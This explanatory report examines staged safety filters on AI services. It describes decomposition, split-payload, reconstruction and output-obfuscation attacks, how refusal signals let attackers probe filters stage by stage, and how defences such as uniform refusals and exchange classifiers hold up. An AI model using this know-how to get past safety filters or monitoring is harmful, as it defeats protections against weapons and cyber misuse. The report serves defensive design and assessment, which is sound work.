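# Decomposed-input attacks on staged safety filters for AI systems

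## Staged safety filters and how inputs are taken apart

A staged safety filter is a series of separate checks on a request to an AI service and on the model's answer. Companies that offer large language models use such filters to keep the models from helping with weapons, computer attacks, fraud and similar harm. *On the Limits of Support-Preserving Alignment and Bounded Filtering* (2026) describes the common layout as one filter on the prompt and another on the output, with the model in between. The model is itself a layer, because its developer has trained it to refuse some requests, and a review of stored traffic can follow. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), an announcement about the company's GPT-6 Astra model, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and offline detection with threat disruption. An Anthropic risk report lists real-time classifier guards, offline monitoring,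 access controls and a bug bounty.

Each check allows a case, blocks it, or escalates it to a slower or more expensive check. Each check examines only part of what passes through the service, so an attacker can sometimes split a harmful request or goal into parts that look harmless when checked.

### One request, stage by stage

Suppose someone asks how to store a lithium battery pack over the winter. The text first goes to the input classifier, a model that judges only the request. The classifier returns a score, such as the probability that the request is harmful, and the service compares the score with a threshold, the value at which the verdict changes. The battery question scores low and goes through. Because the classifier runs before an answer exists, it cannot catch a harmless question that draws a harmful answer. Filters also work under tight limits on computation and delay, so their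 analysis is fairly shallow, while the model behind them can reason at length.

Next, the model receives the request and the conversation so far, and it answers or refuses. It has no information from the user's other conversations unless the service supplies it. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one way to do so, a safeguard named "safety context" that gathers safety signals across conversations.

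The output classifier then judges the answer. *From Judgment to Interference* (2025) distinguishes full detection, which waits for the complete answer, from partial detection, which works while the model is still writing. Chat services usually show text as the model generates it, so a full check comes too late unless the service holds the answer back. The guard in *PLLuM* (2025), a report on a family of Polish language models, filters input and output independently and aborts the stream at the first violation. By then the user may already have the earlier fragments. For Astra, OpenAI uses classifiers on the model's internal activations. These classifiers can pause the stream while a separate check decides whether it should continue.

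A partial answer is harder to judge than a complete one. In *HaloGuard 2.0*, a report on their own output guard, Lenin, Sangameswaran and S (2026) describe two errors that streaming adds. A guard can stop an answer that would have stayed safe, or stop one only after the harmful part has been released. Their guard scores every token (a word or piece of a word) and ends the stream when one token reaches 0.975 or two in a row reach 0.70.

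Their guard gets the prompt as context, and a version trained on conventional data learned to grade the prompt and largely ignore the answer. Given pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same prompt, it handled only 13.9% of the pairs correctly. Nearly all the harmful answers in its training data were harmful from the first token, so the prompt alone predicted the label well enough. An assessor should therefore not assume that an output check depends on the output.

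Later review works from logs and is the stage best placed to compare many conversations and accounts, but it happens after the user has the answer. It also depends on identifiers that link requests. OpenAI says its monitor for unauthorised actions by Astra cannot connect certain API requests into a complete trajectory because they are stateless and carry no persistent conversation identifier.

### Thresholds and errors

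Cognetti and Krishnamachari (2026), in *Jev as an LLM Safety Guardrail*, ran 970 benchmark prompts through a small staged filter and counted what happened at each stage. Their classifier, Jev, returns a probability of harm. The filter blocked prompts that scored 0.90 or more and sent prompts that scored below 0.30 to a small language model without checking its answers. For scores in between, the model answered, Jev scored the answer without the prompt, and the filter blocked answers that scored 0.50 or more.

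| Outcome | Prompts labelled harmful (720) | Benign prompts (250) |
|---|---|---|
| Blocked at input | 661 | 1 |
| Refused by the model | 12 | 3 |
| Blocked at output | 7 | 6 |
| Answered | 40 | 240 |

Including the model's own refusals, this filter stopped 680 of 720 harmful cases, a recall of 94.4%. It flagged 10 of 250 benign cases, a false-positive rate of 4.0%. With a single input threshold of 0.50 and no output check, recall rose to 97.6% and the false-positive rate to 10.8%. Moving a threshold mostly reduces either missed harmful cases or false positives while increasing the other.

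The output check added little in this experiment. Without it, 47 harmful prompts would have got an answer instead of 40, and refusals of benign prompts would have dropped from ten to four. One of the benign prompts refused was a question about choke holds in judo.

"Answered" means only that text reached the user and did not look like a refusal. When one of the researchers read 40 of the unfiltered model's answers to harmful prompts, six turned out to be safe. The benign prompts come from a test set designed to sound risky, so the 4% figure is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports figures for live traffic on Anthropic's service. Its system is a cascade, in which a classifier that uses little compute reads everything and passes suspicious cases to one that uses more. In a month-long trial, the first classifier escalated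 about 5.5% of traffic and the system as a whole flagged 0.05%.

Such small percentages matter because misuse is rare. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) compares monitors by their recall at a fixed false-positive rate under 10%. This is a reasonable way to rank monitors in a laboratory, but on a service with a million benign conversations a day, a 10% rate would mean 100,000 false alarms daily, and even 0.05% would mean 500.

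All the counts in the table come from prompts judged one at a time. A monitor that judges each request on its own is stateless, while one that also uses earlier requests is stateful. Those earlier requests can come from the same conversation, the same account, or all users' traffic. A stateful monitor may keep a long history of one conversation but no record of requests from other accounts.

### Probing, split payloads and decomposition

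People run together three problems here that call for different defences.

Probing means sending varied inputs to learn from the verdicts what a filter lets through. By combining the verdicts, the attacker learns which wording passes and roughly where a threshold lies, but doesn't yet get any harmful help. A stateless check evaluates each attempt separately, and one attempt can look like an ordinary user rephrasing a question. The pattern appears only in a record of the whole run of attempts, so only a stateful monitor or later review could in principle detect it.

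A split payload is harmful content that is divided into pieces within one conversation and reassembled by the model. Cunningham and colleagues found that attackers could get such content past a filter whose input and output classifiers worked separately. The whole content is present inside the service, because the model has it in context and often writes out some of it in the answer. An exchange classifier, which checks the answer together with the request that produced it, could therefore detect the content without records of other conversations.

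In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful goal into separately permissible requests and combines the answers outside the service. *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) adds three conditions: the service refuses the goal when asked directly, the attacker's own model cannot reach the goal without the service, and a stateless classifier should allow each request when it sees that request alone. These conditions exclude cases where the attacker never needed the service and cases where a better input classifier would have stopped the attack.

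Pramod and colleagues formalize the core of the definition as requests *q*₁, …, *q*ₖ that together accomplish a harmful intent *h*, although no single *q*ᵢ does. In the tasks they use, *k* ranges from three to thirteen, with a median of seven.

When an attacker assembles the pieces outside the service, no filter stage receives the finished result. The service can at most recover the full set of requests and its answers to them, and only if a stateful monitor or a later reviewer groups them.

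Researchers use the word differently, which causes some confusion when people compare results. Pramod and colleagues apply it to successive requests in a single conversation with an agent, a model that acts through tools. The agent's own actions carry out the goal, so a monitor with the full transcript has all the information it needs. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, study pieces spread over many user accounts, a pattern close to that of the 2025 espionage campaign that Anthropic reported. Good recall on the single-conversation version is not evidence of good recall on the many-account version, so it is worth checking which version each figure comes from before comparing them.

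### A robot in three questions

A benign case shows why decomposition is hard to catch. A hobbyist who wants to build a small wheeled robot asks three questions on different days: which battery can run a 12-volt load for two hours, how much torque a motor needs to push three kilograms up a ramp, and which distance sensor works in sunlight. Together, the answers make up a good part of a design. But each question could also come from someone with a different purpose. Campers ask about batteries, someone motorising a garden gate may ask about torque, and someone fitting a parking aid may ask about the sensor.

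Here the robot stands in for a goal that the service wants to prevent. The camper's question is what Sun and colleagues call a matched control, a benign request for the same piece of help that an attacker would need. If the camper and the robot builder type the same words, a stateless monitor receives the same input and must treat them alike, so its recall on the builder's requests equals its false-positive rate on the matched controls. A better classifier does not change this, because the two people differ only in what they will do with the answer, and the request contains no information about that.

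Blocking questions at random hinders the project somewhat, because the builder needs every piece. If the project has seven pieces and a monitor blocks 1% of such questions at random, the builder still gets all seven answers 93% of the time (0.99⁷). To reduce that to 50%, the monitor would have to block about 9.4% of these questions, including those from campers and gate owners. Even that rate would be enough only if the builder never asked a blocked question again.

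Real pieces often show more signs of their purpose than this argument assumes. Brown and colleagues argue that the parts of a distributed attack share subtle features that come from its objective, and their monitor looks for these by clustering requests from many accounts. A careless phrase can also reveal the purpose of a single request. The argument therefore applies to careful decompositions, not to every attempt. Grouping requests provides evidence of an attack but not proof, since an electronics teacher preparing a lesson might well ask all three questions in one afternoon.

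### The order of work

For someone who builds or assesses a staged filter, these differences suggest an order of work.

1. Control what verdicts reveal. If an attacker can find a threshold by trial and error, every later stage that relies on a threshold is worth less. The wording of a refusal counts as part of the verdict, and so does the point at which a stream stops.
2. Choose what is read together. Reading the request with the answer addresses split payloads, and it needs no data beyond the current conversation.
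3. Choose how far back to look: one conversation, one account's history, or traffic from many accounts. A longer view costs more. It also brings in errors of its own, because, as Sun and colleagues note, unrelated benign requests can appear harmful once a monitor merges them. OpenAI widens the context of its monitoring for accounts that it assesses as high-risk.
4. Decide who may ask. No log of requests records who pools the answers elsewhere. Identity checks and restricted access are ways to act on the person when the text of the request gives no grounds for a verdict.
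5. Test the whole filter, with requests that arrive in pieces and with matched controls among them. Without the controls, a filter that blocks every question about batteries would get full marks for stopping the robot.

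## Working out what each verdict gives away

Controlling what verdicts reveal, the first item in that order of work, has a well-documented precedent in home Wi-Fi routers. In 2007 the Wi-Fi Alliance, an industry group, introduced Wi-Fi Protected Setup (WPS) so that people with little technical knowledge could connect devices to a secure network. In one WPS mode, anyone who sends the router's eight-digit PIN, which manufacturers often print on the label, gets the network password. In December 2011, Viehböck's *Brute forcing Wi-Fi Protected Setup* revealed a flaw in this mode. Routers confirm the two halves of the PIN separately.

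### A PIN in two halves

The last of the eight digits is a check digit computed from the other seven, so there are 10,000,000 possible PINs. Each attempt takes about 1.3 seconds, so trying every PIN would take about 150 days if the router checked only the complete number.

The router checks the eight digits in two steps. The connecting device first proves that it has the first four, and the router moves on to the other four only if those are right. An error at the first step therefore means that the first half is wrong, while an error at the second means that only the second half is. An attacker can find the first half in at most 10,000 guesses, keep it, and find the second half in at most 1,000 more, because one of its four digits is the check digit. The full search of 11,000 guesses takes just under four hours, and the average search takes half that time.

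If a secret has *k* parts with *m* options each, an attacker who gets one verdict on the whole secret has *m*ᵏ combinations to search. With a separate verdict on each part, *k* × *m* guesses are enough. When the parts have different numbers of options, as they do here, those numbers are multiplied in the first case (10,000 × 1,000 = 10,000,000) and added in the second (10,000 + 1,000 = 11,000).

The sum applies only under three conditions, all of which many routers met. First, the secret has to stay fixed. If a router chose a new PIN after each failure, a first half found on one attempt would be useless on the next. Second, each part has to get its own verdict. Third, retries have to carry little or no penalty.

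Lockout, a forced pause after several failures, removes the last of these conditions. Viehböck calculated how long a complete search would take under different lockout rules. The right-hand column shows the same calculation for a hypothetical router that checks the whole PIN at once.

| Lockout rule | Longest search, halves confirmed separately | Longest search, whole PIN judged at once |
|---|---|---|
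| None | 4 hours | 150 days |
| 1 minute after 3 failures | 2.7 days | about 7 years |
| 60 minutes after 15 failures | 31 days | about 76 years |
| 60 minutes after 10 failures | 46 days | about 114 years |
| 60 minutes after 5 failures | 92 days | about 229 years |

Even under the strictest rule in the table, a patient attacker can find the real PIN, because a router typically runs for months. If the router had given a single verdict on the whole PIN, the mildest rule would have been enough for most homes. Lockout increases the time per guess, so it helps little when an attacker needs few guesses.

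Locking after failed guesses also has a drawback, because anyone who can make guesses can trigger the lock. CERT Coordination Center's *WiFi Protected Setup (WPS) PIN brute force vulnerability* (2011) includes a statement from the manufacturer Technicolor, whose routers locked for five minutes after five failures. In the company's own test, a full search still took almost eight days. Technicolor planned to lock the router after ten wrong PINs until the owner reset it, which stops the search but lets a neighbour disable the feature with ten guesses. One Linksys device that Viehböck tested stopped offering WPS after somewhere between 2 and 150 failures and had not resumed several hours later. He considered this a denial-of-service bug rather than a defence. The CERT Coordination Center knew of no practical solution and advised people to turn the PIN mode off.

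### A password hash in two halves

LAN Manager, Microsoft's network software from 1987, had a similar weakness in how it stored passwords. It kept a hash of each password, a value that is easy to compute from the password and hard to reverse. Microsoft's *Stop using LAN Manager and NTLMv1!* traces the problem to an early limit of seven characters. When faster computers made such passwords easy to guess, the developers raised the limit to fourteen. To keep old passwords working, they hashed the second seven characters separately and attached the result to the first hash.

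Anyone who obtains the stored value can therefore attack each half separately. The system converts lower-case letters to capitals, which leaves 69 possible characters. SANS, a security training organisation, calculates that an attacker needs two searches of 69⁷ (about 7.5 trillion) guesses each, compared with 69¹⁴ (about 55 septillion) guesses for a hash of the whole password. If the second half is empty, its hash is always the same known value, which reveals that the password has fewer than eight characters.

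Lockout would not help here because the attacker tests guesses on their own computer, where no server can count the failures. The same problem arises for an AI service if an attacker can get a copy of its classifier.

### The same arithmetic with three filter stages

Suppose a filter has three stages and an attacker tries many variants of a request that the service should refuse. Each stage passes one variant in 100, independently of the others. If every refusal looks the same, the attacker needs a variant that passes all three stages at once. The chance of this is 1/100 × 1/100 × 1/100, or one in a million, so a blind search takes a million tries on average.

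Now suppose that each refusal shows which stage blocked the request, and that the attacker can keep what worked at one stage while changing something else for the next. Each stage then takes 100 tries on average, or about 300 in total. The saving depends on both assumptions. If every change meant starting again at all three stages, knowing which one had failed would not shorten the search.

Partial concealment gives only partial protection. If two stages return identical refusals but the third is recognisable, an attacker needs an average of 100 × 100 tries for the pair and 100 for the third, or 10,100 in total. That is far more than the 300 needed when all three are recognisable, but only about a hundredth of the number needed when all three are identical.

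The gap between sum and product also depends on how evenly the blocking is spread across the stages. If an attacker's variants passed each stage at the rates in Cognetti and Krishnamachari's experiment, a blind search would take 18 tries on average. Knowing the failing stage and keeping progress would reduce that only to about 15, of which the input classifier accounts for 12. Hiding which stage failed would therefore have added almost no protection in that case. It helps most when several stages are strong and fail on different inputs.

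### Where a filter differs from a PIN

Unlike a PIN, which has one right value, a classifier accepts an enormous set of inputs, and an attacker can use any input that passes and still gets a useful answer. There is no list to work through, so the numbers in the three-stage example are averages, not upper limits, and an unlucky search can take much longer.

The two halves of a PIN are also unrelated, while filter stages often make the same mistakes, since developers may train them on similar data or build them from the same model. Suppose the first stage passes one variant in 100, half of those also pass the second, and half of the variants that pass both also pass the third. A blind search then takes 400 tries on average, compared with a million if the stages were independent and each passed one variant in 100. If the filter reveals which stage rejected each variant, the average falls to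 104. Correlation makes the leak less important, but only because the filter was already weaker than one with independent stages.

A builder can check for this by running the same harmful test requests through each stage alone and then through the whole filter. Three stages that each let through 10% of the requests would together let through 0.1% if they failed independently. If the whole filter lets through 5% instead, the stages mostly catch the same requests, and a fourth stage of the same kind would probably add little.

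Keeping progress is harder with text than with digits. The first half of a PIN stays right whatever follows it, but a rewording that passes one check may fail another or leave the model with a question it no longer answers usefully. The attacker therefore needs more attempts than the simple sum, and nobody can calculate how many more from the pass rates alone.

The service can also change the filter. According to *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, Anthropic updated the biology classifier for its Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 models on 6 August 2026. The company updated its own apps and platform first, with Amazon, Google and Microsoft's cloud services to follow. An update can make an attacker's earlier progress useless, and blocked attempts can supply examples for retraining. But the attacker loses progress only against the stage that changed. In the three-stage example,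 replacing one classifier adds roughly 100 tries if the attacker can tell which stage blocked each attempt. During a gradual rollout, the old version also remains available on platforms that haven't been updated.

The Wi-Fi routers gave the same error for every wrong PIN half, even one that was off by a single digit. A filter can leak more than this if the service returns the classifier's score, because the attacker can then tell which of two blocked attempts came closer to the threshold.

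### What a refusal can reveal

Companies publicly document some of the information that comes back with a refusal, for developers who use their models through an API, the interface by which one program calls another.

Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* describes three refusal formats. A classifier that steps in during an answer sets the stop reason field to "refusal", a failed input or copyright check returns an error code in the 400 range, and the model's own refusal arrives as ordinary text. A caller can therefore tell a classifier refusal from a trained one without any experiment. A classifier refusal usually also includes a policy area. Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* lists cyber harm, biological harm, development of competing AI models, extraction of the model's reasoning, and a general category. These refusals now include more explanation than in September 2025, when Anthropic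 told developers that they came with no message.

On Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, a blocked prompt and a blocked answer look different. A blocked prompt returns an HTTP 400 error, while a blocked answer returns a normal response whose finish reason is "content_filter". Developers can also turn on annotations, which show a severity of safe, low, medium or high for each of four categories (hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm) and whether the filter acted on it. A plain allow-or-block verdict carries at most one bit of information. Four severity levels in each of four categories can carry up to eight bits, though most real responses carry much less because most ratings are "safe".

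When Google's Gemini service rejects a prompt, it returns a code for the reason, according to Google's *Safety and content filters*. It reports blocked prompts and blocked answers in separate fields. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* describes ratings for both the probability and the severity of harm in each category.

These choices help customers of Microsoft and Google, who set some of the thresholds themselves and can't adjust a filter sensibly without knowing what it did. A threshold for rude language also needs less secrecy than a classifier that guards against biological weapons. An assessor should ask what each signal reveals about the stages that guard against the most serious harms.

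| Signal | What an attacker can infer | How a service can reduce it |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | A fixed sentence suggests a classifier, a varied one suggests the model | Use one style for all safety refusals |
| Error code or stop reason | Whether the prompt, the answer or the model's own judgement led to the block | Return one code for all safety refusals |
| Harm category | The policy area, and the classifier too if each area has its own | Keep categories broad |
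| Severity or probability | Whether a change brought the request closer to the threshold | Keep scores in internal logs |
| Response time | Whether an early stage blocked the request, or a slower check read it | Run every stage, or release refusals after a fixed delay |
| Text before a cut-off | Roughly where the output check reacted | Hold the answer until the check finishes |
| Token counts and charges | Whether the model had begun to write | Hard to hide from a customer who pays by the token |
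| A switch to another model | That a classifier declined the request on the first model | Hiding it would mislead users about which model answered |

An application built on an API can hide most of this from its own users by replacing every refusal with the same message. That does not help against an attacker who has an API key and reads the responses directly.

Several signals can reveal the same fact, so removing one may achieve nothing. A service could drop the error code but still reject blocked prompts much faster than it answers others. Anthropic's fallback feature passes a declined request to another model, and Anthropic notes that the wait for the first piece of text then includes the declined attempt. This delay gives away nothing new because the response already shows that the switch happened, but it would reveal the switch in a service that tried to conceal it.

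### Uniform refusals and private filter models

*STACK* (McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2026), an AAAI conference paper led by the research organisation FAR.AI, found that revealing which stage blocked a request weakens a layered filter. Its recommendations address two sources of information, the service's responses and copies of its filter models outside the service.

*STACK* recommends refusals that look alike whether a classifier or the model declined. One way is to have the model write the refusal when a classifier blocks a request. This makes the wording consistent, but the surrounding fields must match too. In *Layered AI Defenses Have Holes*, a summary for a wider audience, McKenzie, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2025) recommend consistent response times as well as formats.

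To hide timing differences, the paper suggests sending a request through all the stages even after an early one has flagged it. This adds little computation on ordinary traffic, since blocked requests are rare. It adds more during an attack, because the model fully processes attempts that a lightweight input classifier would otherwise have stopped. The model may also write harmful text, which the service has to discard safely. A fixed delay would avoid both problems, but answers vary in length, and the delay would have to resemble the time the model takes to produce a real refusal.

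A cascade is harder to make uniform, because the extra wait for the slower classifier may show that a request was borderline, even if the user then gets an answer. Running that classifier on all traffic would hide this but would remove the saving that justified the cascade. A stream that pauses for a second check, as in OpenAI's design for Astra, may show the same thing if the pause is long enough to notice.

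Streaming also limits how alike refusals can look, because a refusal that arrives after two paragraphs is easy to tell from one that arrives before the first word. A service can either hold back the whole answer until the output check finishes, at least in the most sensitive policy areas, or accept that late blocks are recognisable.

*STACK*'s other recommendation is that developers tightly control access to the filter models and avoid exposing them, or close relatives of them, through open-weight releases (models that anyone can download) or public moderation services. It also advises making the filters meaningfully different from models that an attacker could use as a stand-in, for example by training them on private data or starting from a base model that is not public. An attacker with a copy of the filter can test as many variants as they like on their own computer, see every score,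 and leave no trace in the service's logs. Uniform refusals from the service then do little to hide the scores. The LAN Manager hash was so weak for the same reason, since attackers could test guesses on their own computers.

A developer can keep a filter's production weights private and still publish the policy that the filter enforces, its error rates and the results of outside tests. Outside researchers can find more faults in a model that they can download, which is a reasonable objection to keeping the weights private. Cryptographers have also long held that a system should stay secure even when everything about it except the key is public, but a classifier's weights determine which inputs pass, so it has no key that its owner could keep secret while publishing the rest. A small company that uses a downloadable guard model can at least train it further on its own data, although this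 will not necessarily remove the original's weaknesses.

It is uncertain how much these measures would help a commercial service. McKenzie and colleagues tested a filter they built from open models, without streaming, and only on weapons-related content in English. They allowed a false-positive rate of 15%, which they consider far too high for practical use. They suggest uniform refusals and separate models, but not as complete defences. The case for hiding which stage blocked a request depends as much on the arithmetic of sums and products as on this experiment.

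### What honest users need to know

Much of the harm from uniform refusals falls on honest users. Mujtaba (2026), in *Azure OpenAI returns "I cannot assist" despite content filters*, describes a service that refused requests about booking medical appointments and about features for a job portal. The customer had already set the violence and self-harm filters to their least restrictive level and asked Microsoft to investigate. The only explanation was a sentence that the model could have written itself, in which case changing the filters would have had no effect. This single customer's account on a support forum doesn't establish the cause, but it shows how a bare refusal can leave someone adjusting a setting that may be unrelated to the problem.

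The problem is worse with a broader filter. Anthropic describes the safeguards on Fable 5 as intentionally broad and tells users to expect frequent switches to another model in cybersecurity work. The checks also cover files, search results and stored memory, so text the user never typed can trigger a block, and a user who gets no explanation has little chance of finding that text.

Advice on how to recover from a flagged request helps both honest users and attackers. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* suggests that users edit their previous message before trying again. An Azure content-filter error, quoted on a Microsoft community page, includes "Please modify your prompt and retry." This is the right advice for a developer whose harmless request contained an unlucky phrase, but it also describes how attackers probe a filter. Withdrawing the advice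 would make things harder for users who were wrongly blocked.

Honest users and attackers need different details from a refusal, which reduces the conflict between helping one and hindering the other. A user whose work has been blocked needs to know that a safety rule was the cause, roughly which policy area it concerned, and where to appeal. What they should do next rarely depends on whether the input or output classifier acted, or whether the score was 0.93 or 0.97. A sensible refusal would therefore give a broad policy area, a reference number and an appeals link, in the same form for every stage. The stage, score and rule would go into an internal log under that reference number for reviewers.

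Disclosing the policy area gives the attacker some information, and it also identifies the classifier if the service has a separate one for each area. Within one area, the stages can still look the same, and the attacker's chance of getting through is still the product of their pass rates. A successful appeal also gives the attacker a verdict, but a person has to file each appeal and wait for the result, so appeals are a poor way to run hundreds of tests.

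Developers also need to distinguish a safety refusal from an ordinary fault such as an overloaded server. Anthropic sends classifier refusals as successful responses and warns developers that monitoring only error rates will miss them. Separating refusals from faults does not reveal which safety stage acted, so a system can make all its safety refusals look the same and still report other errors clearly.

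How much a refusal explains could also depend on how often the filter is wrong. Anthropic already bills this way. It charges for refusals that arrive before any output in biology, competing-model development and reasoning extraction, where it measured few false positives as of September 2026. The charge is meant to make large-scale attempts at circumvention more expensive. Anthropic does not charge for such refusals in cybersecurity, where harmless work triggers the classifier more often. The same reasoning would support short refusals in policy areas where nearly every block is correct and fuller ones where many are mistaken, rather than short refusals everywhere because one area calls for them.

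### One bit per attempt

Even if a service made every refusal identical in wording, code and timing, the sender would still learn whether each request was answered, and that one bit is enough for a blind search.

Let *r* be the chance that a single try passes the whole filter and gets useful help, and let *R* be the number of tries. One try fails with probability 1 − *r*. If the tries are independent, all of them fail with probability (1 − *r*)ᴿ, so the chance of at least one success is

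1 − (1 − *r*)ᴿ.

| Chance that one try passes (*r*) | 10 tries | 100 tries | 1,000 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 40.1% | 99.4% | over 99.9% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63.4% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63.2% |
| 0.0001% | 0.001% | 0.01% | 0.1% |

The last row shows the three-stage filter with full concealment and independent stages, where one try in a million succeeds. The second row shows a filter that stops 99% of harmful requests. An attacker with 100 tries against that filter succeeds more often than not, without learning anything about the stages. Hiding which stage blocked a request keeps the attacker from beating the stages one at a time, so the tries needed for each stage multiply rather than add. But it doesn't lower *r*, so it adds little protection if *r* is already 1%.

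Independence is a strong assumption, and when it fails the formula can overestimate or underestimate the attacker's success rate. Variants of one request share content, and a filter that detects that content will block them all. Suppose half of all harmful goals never pass, and the other half pass with a chance of 2% per try. The average is still 1%, but after 100 tries the success rate is about 43%, not the 63% the formula gives, and it can never exceed 50%. If an attacker learns from each verdict, *r* rises during the search and the formula's figure is too low. Resending the same text does not count as a new try against a classifier that always returns the same score, although the model may answer differently each time.

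An assessor therefore needs to know both the success rate for a single attempt and how many attempts the service allows. The same formula gives the number of tries that keeps the chance of any success below 5%: a filter with *r* = 1% can allow five, and one with *r* = 0.1% can allow 51. These retry limits work only if the service's identity checks can tell when the same person is trying again. With *r* = 1% and a limit of five tries per account, someone with 20 unlinked accounts has 100 tries and a 63.4% chance of success. In a decomposition attack, the attacker also learns whether each piece of the task was allowed or blocked, and can use this to choose what to ask next.

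## Classifying the request and the answer together

Uniform refusals don't stop harmful content when every check examines only pieces of it. Network engineers met this problem in the 1990s, when companies began to install intrusion detection systems, which monitor network traffic and raise an alarm at signs of an attack. Most of these systems searched for known strings of text, but computers send data in packets, and the same message can be sent in one packet or split across fifty.

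Ptacek and Newsham (1998), in *Insertion, Evasion, and Denial of Service*, tested four of the most popular commercial intrusion detection systems with a web request that all four recognised as an attack. They then split the request into fragments of 8 or 24 bytes. The receiving computer reassembled the fragments, as the internet protocol requires, and read the complete request, but none of the four systems handled the fragments correctly.

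### Reassembling before inspecting

The remedy is for the detector to collect the fragments and rebuild the message before searching it. It has to rebuild the message exactly as the receiver does, which is difficult because fragments can arrive twice or out of order, and two fragments can contain different bytes where they overlap. Ptacek and Newsham found that Windows NT 4.0 always kept the bytes that arrived first, while several other operating systems let newer bytes replace them in some positions. If the detector and the receiver follow different rules, the detector searches a different message from the one the receiver reads.

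Handley, Paxson and Kreibich (2001), in *Network Intrusion Detection*, proposed a traffic normaliser, a device that rewrites traffic in transit so that it can be read only one way. For example, if a sender transmits the same stretch of data twice with different contents, the normaliser can replace the second version with the first, so that the detector and the receiver get the same bytes. They identified more than 70 such corrections. They also considered treating ambiguous traffic as suspicious in itself, but ordinary networks carry enough odd but harmless traffic that many of the alarms would be false.

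Reassembly takes memory, because the detector has to keep each fragment until the rest arrive. An attacker can use up that memory by sending fragments of messages it never completes. Handley and colleagues acknowledged that more normalisation generally means more stored state and lower performance.

In an AI service, the receiver is the model, which can combine pieces of text by any rule that a user can explain in words. Language models have no specification for reading prompts comparable to the internet protocol's rules for ordering fragments, so nobody can list the corrections that a prompt normaliser would need. Once the model starts to answer, however, a filter can use the answer as evidence of how the model read the request.

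### What separate classifiers miss

Cunningham and colleagues started from Anthropic's previous filter, which had an input classifier and an output classifier that read the answer without the request. Further testing showed that this filter missed two kinds of attack.

In one type of attack, called a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a payload and scatters the pieces through a longer, harmless text. The input classifier receives all the pieces but has to detect that they belong together, usually with far less computation than the model has.

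In output obfuscation, the model writes its answer in a disguised form. A classifier can recognise some disguises, such as a standard encoding, from the answer alone. Disguises are harder to recognise when the meaning of the answer depends on the request. For example, "Two in the morning and one at night" could be about tablets, buses or feeds for a baby, depending on the question. An output classifier that never receives the question cannot tell which is meant, however good its training.

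Attackers can combine the two, since a split request is of little use if the output classifier then blocks a plain answer.

Splitting the request and disguising the answer both tend to make the model perform worse. Cunningham and colleagues tested two attacks that used these techniques on Claude Opus 4, with difficult multiple-choice science questions from GPQA Diamond. Accuracy fell from 74.2% to 32.3% with one attack and to 49% with the other. Each question has four options, so guessing would score about 25%, and the model kept only about 15% of its lead over guessing in the first case and about half in the second. Someone who gets past a filter this way may well get wrong answers and, without expertise, may be unable to tell.

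A builder can't count on this performance loss as protection. The gap between 32.3% and 49% suggests that some disguises reduce performance much less than others, and Cunningham and colleagues think attackers can probably find methods that reduce it even less. Neither of the two methods used a disguise that depends on the request, so the effect of such disguises is unknown. Performance might also drop less on tasks that take less reasoning than GPQA questions.

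### How an exchange classifier works

Cunningham and colleagues replaced both classifiers with a single exchange classifier, which works in three steps.

1. It reads the prompt before the model answers, as an input classifier would, and the service can block the request at this point.
2. As the model writes, the classifier takes in the new tokens in batches. Each time, it scores the exchange so far, meaning the conversation and the answer up to that token.
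3. If the score crosses the threshold, the service stops the answer. Otherwise the next batch follows.

Rereading everything for each batch would take a lot of compute. With a 1,000-token prompt and a 1,000-token answer checked in batches of 100 tokens, the classifier would read 15,500 tokens during the answer. Prompt caching avoids most of this work by storing the intermediate results for text the classifier has already read, so each of the 2,000 tokens needs full processing only once.

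Cunningham and colleagues found that when the model reassembled a split payload in its answer, the result often resembled the ciphers that input classifiers already learn to block. A substituted vocabulary is also easier to recognise when the classifier has the text that defines it.

They ran their ordinary input classifier, fine-tuned from the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, on exchanges without any special training. Its success suggests that the old filter had mainly lacked information. Other classifiers may not use the extra information, as Lenin and colleagues found with the guard that largely ignored the answer. Anyone who adopts an exchange classifier should therefore test it, as they did, on pairs of safe and unsafe answers to the same request.

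### Did it stop more attacks?

Anthropic offered bounties of up to $25,000, and later $35,000, to outside participants who could find a universal bypass, a single method that gets past the safeguards on most questions in a field. The participants received eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Language models graded each answer against a list of points drawn from the answers of an unguarded model, and an answer counted if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's. A method that succeeded on six or more of the eight questions was a "high-risk vulnerability". The researchers compared the two filters with both set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary users' ChatGPT conversations.

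Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the old filter with 695,000 queries, or one per 53,000. In the exchange classifier they found two with 226,000 queries, or one per 113,000. Four methods got all eight questions answered despite the old filter, and participants estimated that these took 27 hours of work on average. One method did so against the exchange classifier, and it took 100 hours. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute than the old filter, because a model the size of Haiku now read the answers as well as the prompts.

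The rate of discovery fell by half, but the counts are small. At the old rate, 226,000 queries would have produced λ = 13 × 226/695, or about 4.2 vulnerabilities. If discoveries arrive at random, the chance of two or fewer is

e^(−λ) × (1 + λ + λ²/2) ≈ 0.21.

A filter no better than the old one would have done as well as the new classifier about one time in five. The old rate is an estimate from 13 events, and allowing for that uncertainty raises the figure to about one in four. The true figure is probably higher still, because one participant may send thousands of related queries, which are not independent trials.

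The two filters also guarded different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the old one and Claude Opus 4 for the new one. Cunningham and colleagues consider this a minor problem because earlier Anthropic research had found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier. The difference between the classifiers is harder to dismiss, since the old output classifier was a smaller model than Haiku. Some of the improvement may have come from using a larger model to read the answers, not from also showing it the request. Testing an output-only classifier of the same size as the new one would have separated the two effects, but the researchers did not report such a test.

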